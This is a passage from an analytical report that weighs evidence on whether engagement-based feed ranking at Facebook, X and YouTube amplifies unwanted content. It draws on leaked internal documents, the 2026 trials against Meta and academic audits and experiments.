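Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. KEYT reports that Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. This finding seems to support the multipliers better than it supports a thirtyfold gap between a like and a comment.

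Suppose the ranker multiplied its predictions by these points. A photo of a friend's dog, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment, would score 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A stranger's post insulting some group, with a 2% chance each of a like, an angry reaction and a significant comment, would score 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.72. A multiplier of 3 for friends would raise the dog photo's score to 0.75, just above the stranger's post. Which post ranked higher would therefore depend on whether the friend multiplier was large enough to offset the points for angry reactions and comments.

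In tests that August, time spent fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. "Maximize usage" describes this change reasonably well, but EPIC's phrase "maximize time spent" does not, since Facebook accepted less time spent to get more interaction and daily users.

### What Facebook's researchers found

In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Data scientists found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to people, but concluded that the harm from emphasizing reshares and comments outweighed this benefit. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

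Publishers and political parties complained too. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Polish party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India gave similar accounts.

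These complaints fit the feedback loop in which creators adapt to the ranking, but they come from organizations with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties that have become more hostile may want to blame Facebook for the change. An outside firm, Constella Intelligence, counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics over 15 months. That period followed clashes over Catalan separatism, which would probably have increased hostility under any ranking.

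Facebook's own policy also allowed much of this content, so it was not "unwanted" in that sense. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that in September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that Facebook would not suppress hostile posts about groups unless the posts specifically violated its rules. The findings about misinformation and violence are closer to EPIC's claim, but the prevalence of such posts among reshares does not by itself measure how much the ranking amplified them.

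Facebook's tests of one term in the score, "downstream MSI", came closer to measuring that. The term raised a post's position in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares, whom the user might never have met, would comment on it or share it. When Facebook reduced the term for posts about civic matters and health, false content spread less. Because the tests changed the ranking and compared the results, they are much better evidence of cause than the complaints are, though Hagey and Horwitz do not report the size of the effect.

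Facebook adopted the reduction for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In a memo to colleagues that April, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

This is the clearest documented case of the company knowing about a problem and keeping the setting that caused it to protect usage. Facebook's staff had identified the term responsible and shown that they could reduce it. Zuckerberg's condition also meant judging the fix by the same measure that had caused the problem. The memo is one side's account of a meeting, but Stepanov wrote it at the time, for people who would have to act on it. It does not show how much the wider change would have reduced MSI, or that Zuckerberg would have refused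 a change that lowered it only slightly.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president whose declaration EPIC quotes in the California case, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, replied to the *Wall Street Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some societies had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it is not a rebuttal of the test results on false content.

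### The price of an angry reaction

The record on Facebook's emoji reactions is longer, and Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed it from the Haugen documents in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

| Period | Angry reaction, in likes | Love reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook gave emoji reactions a high weight to reverse the fall in posting and conversation, reasoning that an emoji took more effort than a like and so indicated a stronger response. In 2017 the company told the technology site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". They counted five times as much, which is a reason to be cautious about the company's other public descriptions of its ranking.

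Angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points a week across the site, and love reactions 55 billion. The weight was still a problem because, as data scientists found in 2019, angry reactions were "much more frequent" on toxic political posts, low-quality news, anti-vaccine content and posts containing political or health misinformation.

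Staff proposed that year to cut the weight of the angry reaction to that of a like, or to zero. At the last minute, Facebook decided not to do so worldwide. One employee wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions; the recorded reason was not a loss of usage. Others had argued that anger was a basic human feeling and might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Facebook knew that the reaction was associated with misinformation and could have changed its weight at any time, so this was a decision to treat all emotions alike rather than a failure of control. Still, the wish for more engagement explains why the weight was high to begin with.

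When Facebook finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. But Facebook adjusted other weights at around the same time, including those for "love" and for one-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not be the only cause. The result is consistent with the fall in usage in the browser-extension experiment, because changing one small term in a score is a much milder intervention than hiding toxic text altogether.

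The documents also describe a case in which staff did lack control. Facebook demoted some posts by halving their scores. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion still left it about a million times higher than a typical score, so the post stayed at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote. Employees had chosen the weights and the penalty but had not foreseen how the two would combine.

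A related problem arose with live video. Facebook wanted people to use the feature, so it let the weight go as high as 600. Staff found that this had helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast, an effect they had failed to predict. Within days of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60 as an emergency measure.

### Recommendations to join extremist groups

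Facebook's best-known internal statistic is older than the MSI change and concerns a different recommender. In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook. Most of these groups were private or secret. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

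The 64% figure lacks a baseline, such as the share of joins to gardening groups that came from recommendations. If that share was also 64%, the tools were treating extremist groups like any others, and the figure mostly measures how people found groups on Facebook. If it was 30%, the tools were probably favouring extremist groups. The published account does not give that comparison or define "extremist", and it does not establish how many of the people who joined would have found the groups anyway.

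The statistic shows that Facebook's software was recommending groups that its own researchers considered extremist, and that the company knew this by 2016. It is less clear whether the groups broke Facebook's rules at the time. Zuckerberg said in February 2020 that Facebook tried not to recommend groups that violated its policies or were polarising, and a spokeswoman said the company had changed since 2016. Facebook declined to say how it had dealt with the problem described in the presentation.

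Horwitz and Seetharaman also report that Common Ground, a Facebook team that proposed remedies for divisive content, warned in mid-2018 that some of its own ideas were "antigrowth" and would require the company to "take a moral stance". Facebook later disbanded the team. Staff expected these ideas to reduce usage before anyone had launched them, and the article cites no test that measured the effect.

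Another proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the influence of hyperactive users. Somebody who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts gives the software a hundred times as many signals as somebody who interacts with 15, and Facebook had found such users to be far more partisan than average. D'Ignazi and colleagues later modelled the same tilt towards highly active, partisan users. Joel Kaplan, then the head of policy, objected that the change could hurt publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. According to people briefed on the meeting, Zuckerberg decided to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%.

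The objections to Sparing Sharing were about fairness and politics, since the change would have affected conservatives more in the United States. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team proposed it, left within the year and later complained that executives focused too narrowly on American politics. Kaplan said he had been trying to make the vetting of such changes more rigorous and had approved some of them. Much of this account depends on unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, but the disagreement was over whether the company should change its ranking, and neither side suggested that it couldn't.

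### Vaccine posts and their comments

As an example of a feed that amplifies what its operator's policy forbids, EPIC cites a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Horwitz and Glazer, *How Facebook Hobbled Mark Zuckerberg’s Bid to Get America Vaccinated*. In mid-March 2021, Zuckerberg announced that he wanted Facebook to help bring 50 million people to Covid-19 vaccines. The article's opening, which appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *How Mark Zuckerberg’s plans to ‘get America vaccinated’ were undermined by… Facebook* (2021), describes more than a month of warnings from company researchers, who had found that anti-vaccine rhetoric filled the comments on vaccine posts, often under the factual posts that Facebook wanted to promote.

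One Facebook memo estimated that about 41% of comments on English-language vaccine posts risked discouraging vaccination, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook’s Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial* (2021). *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press article on the Haugen documents published by WHYY, cites company research from February 2021 that put the share of anti-vaccine or vaccine-reluctant comments at up to 60%. Facebook was running a vaccination campaign, but UNICEF and the World Health Organization declined to use free advertising on the platform because of the comments.

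The comments have two weaknesses as evidence for EPIC's point. Neither percentage compares one ranking with another, so the comments could have been just as hostile under a chronological feed. Facebook also had no rule against such comments when staff looked for one. EPIC says the episode demonstrates a violation of the company's content policy, but a comment expressing doubt about a vaccine did not necessarily violate that policy, even though it undermined the chief executive's stated aim.

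An experiment on the posts themselves gives EPIC better support. Facebook's researchers ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity for more than 6,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. These users saw nearly 12% less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from authoritative health organisations. They also had 7% fewer negative interactions.

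The usual ranking showed people about 14% more debunked content than the alternative did. Facebook said it wanted to limit debunked claims, so the usual ranking amplified unwanted content relative to the alternative. But the alternative was far from a neutral baseline, because a ranking built to favour trustworthy sources ought to show fewer falsehoods than almost any other. The test also covered only one subject during an unusual few months.

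The episode provides mixed evidence about how much control Facebook had over the comments. Staff could not reliably find the hostile ones. One memo called detection "bad in English" and practically non-existent in other languages. But Facebook could have switched off comments on vaccine posts until detection improved, a crude remedy that employees were already discussing on 2 March. Facebook did not adopt the proposal and instead announced labels describing the vaccines as safe.

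The company had more control over the posts. Its researchers had a ranking that worked, and colleagues asked why they shouldn't launch it immediately. Facebook adopted many of the findings about a month later and shelved others. It said it had needed time to consider and implement the changes. Critics such as Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate attributed the delay to fear of losing engagement. They may be right, but none of the messages in the published excerpts gives that reason, whereas Stepanov's memo on downstream MSI does.

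In the communities where distrust of vaccines was highest, half of the views of anti-vaccine content went to posts from just 111 accounts. A company that could identify those accounts could limit their reach without software for interpreting claims about vaccines.

EPIC concludes from the episode that people at Facebook lacked control over what the algorithm selected. That is partly true of the comments, but the experiment suggests that staff could control the selection of posts, because they changed it within weeks of deciding to try.

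### Borderline content and the competition with TikTok

In March 2026 the BBC published interviews with more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders. An engineer at Meta said senior managers had told him to let feeds show more "borderline" harmful content, including misogyny and conspiracy theories, so that Meta could compete with TikTok. In MyJoyOnline's republication of the report, he recalled managers more or less telling his team that the reason was a fall in the share price.

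If the account is accurate, Meta deliberately relaxed the demotions that Zuckerberg had announced in 2018 as the remedy for borderline posts. The engineer says people chose to show such content because they expected it to increase usage. This would support EPIC's claim about the commercial motive, but not its picture of staff who cannot control the system. Once a company decides to stop demoting a kind of post, that kind of post also no longer counts as content the company says it wants shown less, unless its published policy still says so.

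*How Meta and TikTok turn user rage into revenue* (Lapienyte, 2026), an opinion piece that sides with the whistleblowers, notes that the companies denied wrongdoing. An interview in which an engineer recalls a manager's reasons is weaker evidence than a memo from the time. The engineer's account fits the 2018 findings and Meta's later retreat from its general guideline on borderline content, but Meta attributes that retreat to personalisation.

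### What the 2026 trials decided

Two juries ruled against Meta in the same week of March 2026, but neither had to decide whether a feed amplified content that its operator prohibits.

On 24 March, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta. The state had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, and the jurors had to count the people under 18 who used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would otherwise have stayed away. They counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. The verdict is therefore mainly about the difference between what Meta knew and what it told people. News reports such as Newsday (2026) summarised it more broadly, as a finding that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms.

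On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a single plaintiff, known as KGM. Jurors accepted that design features had caused KGM's problematic use of Instagram and YouTube, according to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*. Daily Citizen's *Juries in California, New Mexico Rule Against Meta* adds that they found the companies' conduct met the legal standard of malice, which allows punitive damages.

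Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs have a better chance when they challenge design features such as infinite scroll than when they challenge particular videos. As a result, the trials have produced a good deal of evidence that companies designed their apps to be hard to put down, and less about which posts the ranking favours. Evidence that an app is hard to put down doesn't show that its ranking favours harmful posts, because a feed of harmless ones could have the same effect.

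The fullest public findings came on 6 August, after a second phase of the case, held without a jury. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Many of the findings are about design. A 2020 presentation on Instagram showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and then to less time spent. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use over one week, but neither presentation provides evidence about unwanted content.

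Other findings concern what the software recommended. In June 2019, Meta's own tests showed that when users followed minors' accounts, Instagram recommended similar accounts and, in Explore, photos of teenagers. According to a document from the same month, teenagers made up 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who had behaved inappropriately towards children. In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that People You May Know, Facebook's feature for suggesting contacts, was responsible for 80% of "violating" connections between adults and minors.

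These numbers need the same caution as the 64% figure for extremist groups. Judging whether the software favoured such matches would require knowing how often it recommended teenagers to other adults, and what share of all connections began with People You May Know. The 80% figure also comes from a single chat remark, with no method given. The 2019 test is stronger evidence because someone followed minors' accounts and observed the recommendations that resulted.

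As with videos B and C in the toy example, software that learns from behaviour will place accounts with the same followers close together. Arturo Béjar, who also took part in the Teen Accounts tests, testified that the product is good at connecting people with their interests, and that "if your interest is little girls, it will be really good at" that too. A photo of a teenager at a football match breaks no rule, so a classifier that examined it would not flag it. Meta did not want the photo matched with a viewer who had that interest. EPIC's description of a machine that evaluates users and not messages fits this case better than it fits the others.

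Meta's staff knew about the pattern by 2019. The passages on these tests record neither a proposal to stop it nor a reason for refusing one, so they do not show whether the company chose not to act in order to protect usage. They do undermine the idea that no one could control it. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta not to recommend a child's account to an adult's. Such a rule requires reliable estimates of users' ages, but not a new objective or any understanding of the posts.

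An internal presentation from June 2023 comes closest to linking engagement with unwanted content in general. It stated that teenagers had "worse integrity experiences than adults" and that their ranking was "especially driven by engagement terms". "Integrity" is Meta's term for work against harmful content and behaviour. The two statements do not establish that the engagement terms caused the worse experiences. Teenagers also differ from adults in what they search for, whom they follow and what strangers send them, which could explain the result, and the judgment cites no experiment that reduced the engagement terms for teenagers.

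Narayanan testified in the case as an expert on algorithms. He said Meta could optimise for safety, ask users more often what they value, and measure long-term effects rather than rely on the short experiments he found it commonly used. Another expert, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that Meta's published figures on rule-breaking content depend on the company's own ability to detect problems. TikTok's staff had made a similar complaint about their company's public metrics.

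Trial evidence has an advantage over leaks because the other side can cross-examine witnesses and produce documents that give a different picture. It is also biased, because each side selects the documents and pays for the experts that help its case. The judge decides which side is more convincing on the whole record, without running a new test. Biedscheid largely preferred the state's witnesses. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and that the claims misrepresented the facts. It plans to appeal.

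Judge Biedscheid did not restrict the ranking itself, reasoning that competitors use the same features and that restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* quotes the judge's other reason, that changing how the platform displays content had "clear Section 230 and First Amendment implications". Meta may therefore keep ranking New Mexico teenagers' feeds by predicted engagement while the appeal proceeds.

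## What audits and experiments on feeds have found

Outside researchers can compare feeds without relying on the tests a company chose to run or the evidence lawyers chose to present in court. In an audit, they record what a ranked feed shows and compare it with a baseline, usually a chronological feed. In an experiment, they change the feed for randomly chosen people, which also lets them measure effects on opinions and time spent. The results are mixed, partly because researchers define bad content in different ways. Few researchers check posts against the operator's own rules, which a direct test of EPIC's claim would require.

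### Posts that break the operator's rules

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) is one of the few studies that checked videos against the platform's own rules. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people installed it, and Mozilla collected 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's Community Guidelines or came close enough that YouTube should not have recommended them. About 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos, and volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

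This is good evidence that YouTube sometimes recommended videos that broke its own policy, but it doesn't show how often. The volunteers chose what to report, and people who join a project about regrettable videos may not be typical viewers. The 40% figure compares recommendations with searches, and someone who searches for a conspiracy video presumably expects to get one. To measure amplification, Mozilla would have needed to know what a different recommender would have shown the same people.

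Other work on YouTube gives more weight to viewers' choices. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that viewers were found to reach extreme channels often through subscriptions and links on other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected YouTube of leading people to extreme videos step by step. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen et al., 2023) reported this pattern in browsing data from 2020. YouTube had by then been demoting borderline videos for over a year, so the finding applies to the recommender after that change. A channel can also be extreme without breaking any rule.

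Much of the remaining research judges the source of a post instead of the post itself. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to run the largest experiment of this kind, around the 2020 US presidential election. They gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months and left a control group on the usual ranking. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

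The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed did on both platforms, and over two-thirds more on Facebook. But Facebook's ranked feed showed people more uncivil posts and slurs.

A companion experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), kept Facebook's ranking but removed reshared posts. People then saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. This fits what Facebook's data scientists had found about reshares in 2018. Together, the two experiments suggest that some features of Facebook's feed spread untrustworthy content while others limited it, and that the limiting features had the larger overall effect during the trial.

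D'Ignazi and colleagues note that the 2020 experiments set off a debate about their context and validity. One dispute concerned the period of the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed in early November 2020 to limit untrustworthy news. They estimated that the share of misinformation in what users saw fell by at least 24%. The control group therefore had an unusually strict version of the ranking for much of the trial.

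This weakens the finding but probably does not reverse it. Suppose the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole trial and did not affect the chronological feed. The chronological feed would then have shown about 1.67 × 0.76 = 1.27 times as much untrustworthy content as the normal ranked feed. The measures would have had to cut such content by 40% to explain the whole difference. However, the dispute means the experiment cannot be used as a measurement of Facebook's ordinary feed.

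In their September 2026 study of X, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao labelled about 2% of a collection of 40 million tweets about the 2024 election according to the websites the tweets linked to. They based the low-credibility label on lists kept by fact-checkers and similar organisations, not on X's rules. Among 18,884 labelled original tweets, those linking to low-credibility sites received on average a third as many views as those linking to mainstream news.

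Low-credibility tweets therefore had no overall advantage. But this comparison does not show that the ranking held them back, because mainstream outlets probably have far more followers. Li and Gao also cite an observational study by Corsi (2024) that did find amplification of low-credibility content on Twitter.

None of these studies counts rule-breaking posts in both a ranked feed and an alternative one, so none directly measures the amplification of prohibited content. The Facebook experiment comes closest, and its result for untrustworthy sources goes against EPIC's claim.

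### Divisive posts that the rules allow

The evidence of amplification is much stronger for angry and partisan posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

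Tweets in the ranked set expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological set. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would have been angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and its ratings showed differences in the same direction, so the results do not depend only on how partisan readers perceive their opponents.

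The study also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. These results reflect what readers wanted, and the study did not check whether any tweet broke Twitter's rules. *Crowdsourced Audit of Twitter's Recommender Systems* (Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) also found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets compared with a chronological feed.

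*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X's feed with a broader measure of what people care about. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about their personal values. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, based on a standard psychological list of 19 values such as caring, achievement and tradition. They then examined which posts from followed accounts X promoted into the For You feed, excluding other accounts so that the wider pool of posts in For You could not distort the comparison.

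Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The correlation between people's values and what X promoted was −0.15, so the values people ranked highly were, if anything, less likely to be promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

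Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the content they replied to matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. A person who replies to argue with a post still gives the software a reply to learn from. Twitter's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a like, though the ratio had fallen to ten by August 2026. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the individual data covered only 961 engagements by 149 people and the researchers did not change anybody's feed.

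They also found that X most promoted the values of tradition, security and obedience to rules, which complicates the idea that engagement ranking simply promotes excitement and novelty. X demoted caring and dependability, but also achievement and similar forms of self-promotion.

### Effects on people's attitudes

Most of the large experiments were designed to measure whether feeds change people's minds, though EPIC's claim does not depend on this. A common outcome measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers often ask people to rate both feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100.

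In the 2020 election experiments, the chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. Removing reshares or political advertisements, or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not change polarisation either. The trials were large, so they are good evidence against big effects on individual users over a few months.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found something different on X. The 2023 experiment randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the other feed, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

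Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people towards conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change altered affective polarisation or which party people said they supported. The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news media. They assessed content by political leaning, so the study does not classify any of it as unwanted.

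People who moved to the algorithmic feed on X began to follow conservative activists, and those who later left it kept following them. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram only turned the algorithm off, so it could have missed effects that the algorithm had already had. This may help explain the results from Meta, but the findings from X do not establish that Facebook's algorithm had such effects before 2020.

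Two other experiments started with the platform's ranking and rearranged the results. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, then moved them down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers used their own definition of hostility, which covers a great deal that X's rules allow.

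The Prosocial Ranking Challenge applied the same technique for longer and to more platforms. Stray and colleagues compared the usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit with five alternatives, between September 2024 and February 2025:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
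- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradicted common beliefs about Democrats or Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable.
- Add News inserted reports from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, though this result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare the narrowing with an average rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for political opponents or support for political violence.

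The effect is small, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received news or stereotype-challenging posts. The sample leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed the final survey, although people in the test groups were no more likely to drop out than those in the control group.

These trials suggest that hostile posts have some effect on how people feel about the other party. In a study by Milli and colleagues, people said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their opponents than the chronological ones did, by 0.17 standard deviations. But they gave these ratings straight after reading the tweets, so the ratings are weak evidence of their opinions months later.

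### Why the findings conflict

Several of these results seem to contradict each other until one compares the baselines and the standards.

| Study | Platform and period | Baseline | Standard for the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, late 2020 | Chronological feed | Reliability of sources, civility |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Chronological feed | Readers' own ratings |
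| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Chronological feed | Political leaning |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, September and October 2024 | All posts from followed accounts | Users' stated values |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | X's usual ranking | Researchers' definition of hostility |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Usual rankings | Researchers' definitions of constructive and toxic posts |
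| Li and Gao | Reconstruction of X's 2023 ranker | The same ranker with its original formula | Outside ratings of websites |

No study in the table uses the operator's policy as its standard. Some of the conflict between the studies also disappears when their outcomes are considered separately. Guess and colleagues found that ranking reduced untrustworthy content, while Milli and colleagues found that it amplified anger. Both can be true, and on Facebook ranking did increase incivility while reducing content from untrustworthy sources.

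A chronological baseline also removes parts of the ranking system that don't pursue engagement. In the Facebook experiment, switching to a chronological feed turned off the engagement predictions and the company's demotions together, so the comparison could not separate their effects. In an invented example, 3% of posts in a chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources. Ranking by predicted engagement alone would raise this to 6%, but demotions bring it down to 2%. An experiment comparing the finished feed with the chronological one would find that ranking reduced untrustworthy content by a third, even though the engagement predictions alone would have doubled it.

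The algorithm also affects the chronological feed. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed. Milli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their audit, and Gauthier and colleagues observed it on X. Creators may also have learned to write posts that the ranking rewards. Both effects make the two feeds more similar, so comparing them would understate how much the algorithm has changed what people see.

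Platforms keep changing their ranking algorithms. Milli and colleagues collected the tweets for their study the month before Twitter first published its code, and X has since replaced the model and cut the weight on replies. Facebook's emergency measures show that even a three-month trial may cover more than one version of a ranking. Researchers need to repeat a result from 2023 before applying it to the feed of late 2026.

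Most trials are also too short or too small to measure all of a ranking's effects. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge probably lasted long enough for users to adjust to the new rankings, but the ten-day trial on X did not. No experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can show how politicians and other creators would behave if a platform changed everyone's feed.

Averages can also hide effects on a minority of users. Stray and colleagues point to growing evidence that most users seldom encounter untrustworthy content. Removing it from everyone's feed would change little for the average user, even if it greatly affected the few who see a lot of it.

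### Is the engagement goal the cause?

A test of whether ranking for engagement promotes a certain kind of post would keep the pool of posts and the moderation the same and change only the ranking goal. Milli and colleagues did a small version of this. They reordered the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scoring a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The top ten formed a feed ranked by stated preference.

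Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups. Because both feeds drew on the same small pool of tweets, this comparison isolates the effect of the goal better than a comparison with a chronological feed would. It doesn't isolate it completely, because engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the tweets.

The preference-based feed showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Ranking by what people say they want therefore differs from ranking by engagement, but it does not automatically make a feed less divisive.

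*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a feed's order changes when people choose the goal themselves. Participants used controls to say which values they wanted to see more or less of, and software reordered their X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order had almost no relation to X's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.06. This means that for two posts picked at random from a feed, both orders put the same one first only about 53% of the time. This is strong evidence that the goal affects a feed's order, though the study does not measure how many unwanted posts moved up or down.

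Li and Gao tested the goal in a simulation. They rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranker on a smaller scale, kept the posts, simulated users and predictions fixed, and changed only the formula that combines the predictions. They suspected that a weighted sum lets quick reactions make up for a lack of considered ones, so a post can rank high on likes and retweets alone. In the election data, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of combined replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility tweets and 46% on mainstream ones.

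Their alternative multiplies a post's usual score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − θ)/s))

where r is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold and s sets how sharply the gate opens around it. The gate is one half when r equals θ, and it approaches 1 as r rises.

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. At the 2023 weights, it gets 1.35 points for the reply and 0.15 for the like, or 1.50 in total. Post B has a 5% chance of a reply, a 55% chance of a retweet and an 80% chance of a like, which gives 0.675 + 0.55 + 0.40 = 1.625. B ranks first under the usual formula. With a threshold of 1 and s = 0.25, the gate is 0.80 for A and 0.21 for B, so their scores become 1.20 and 0.35, and A ranks first.

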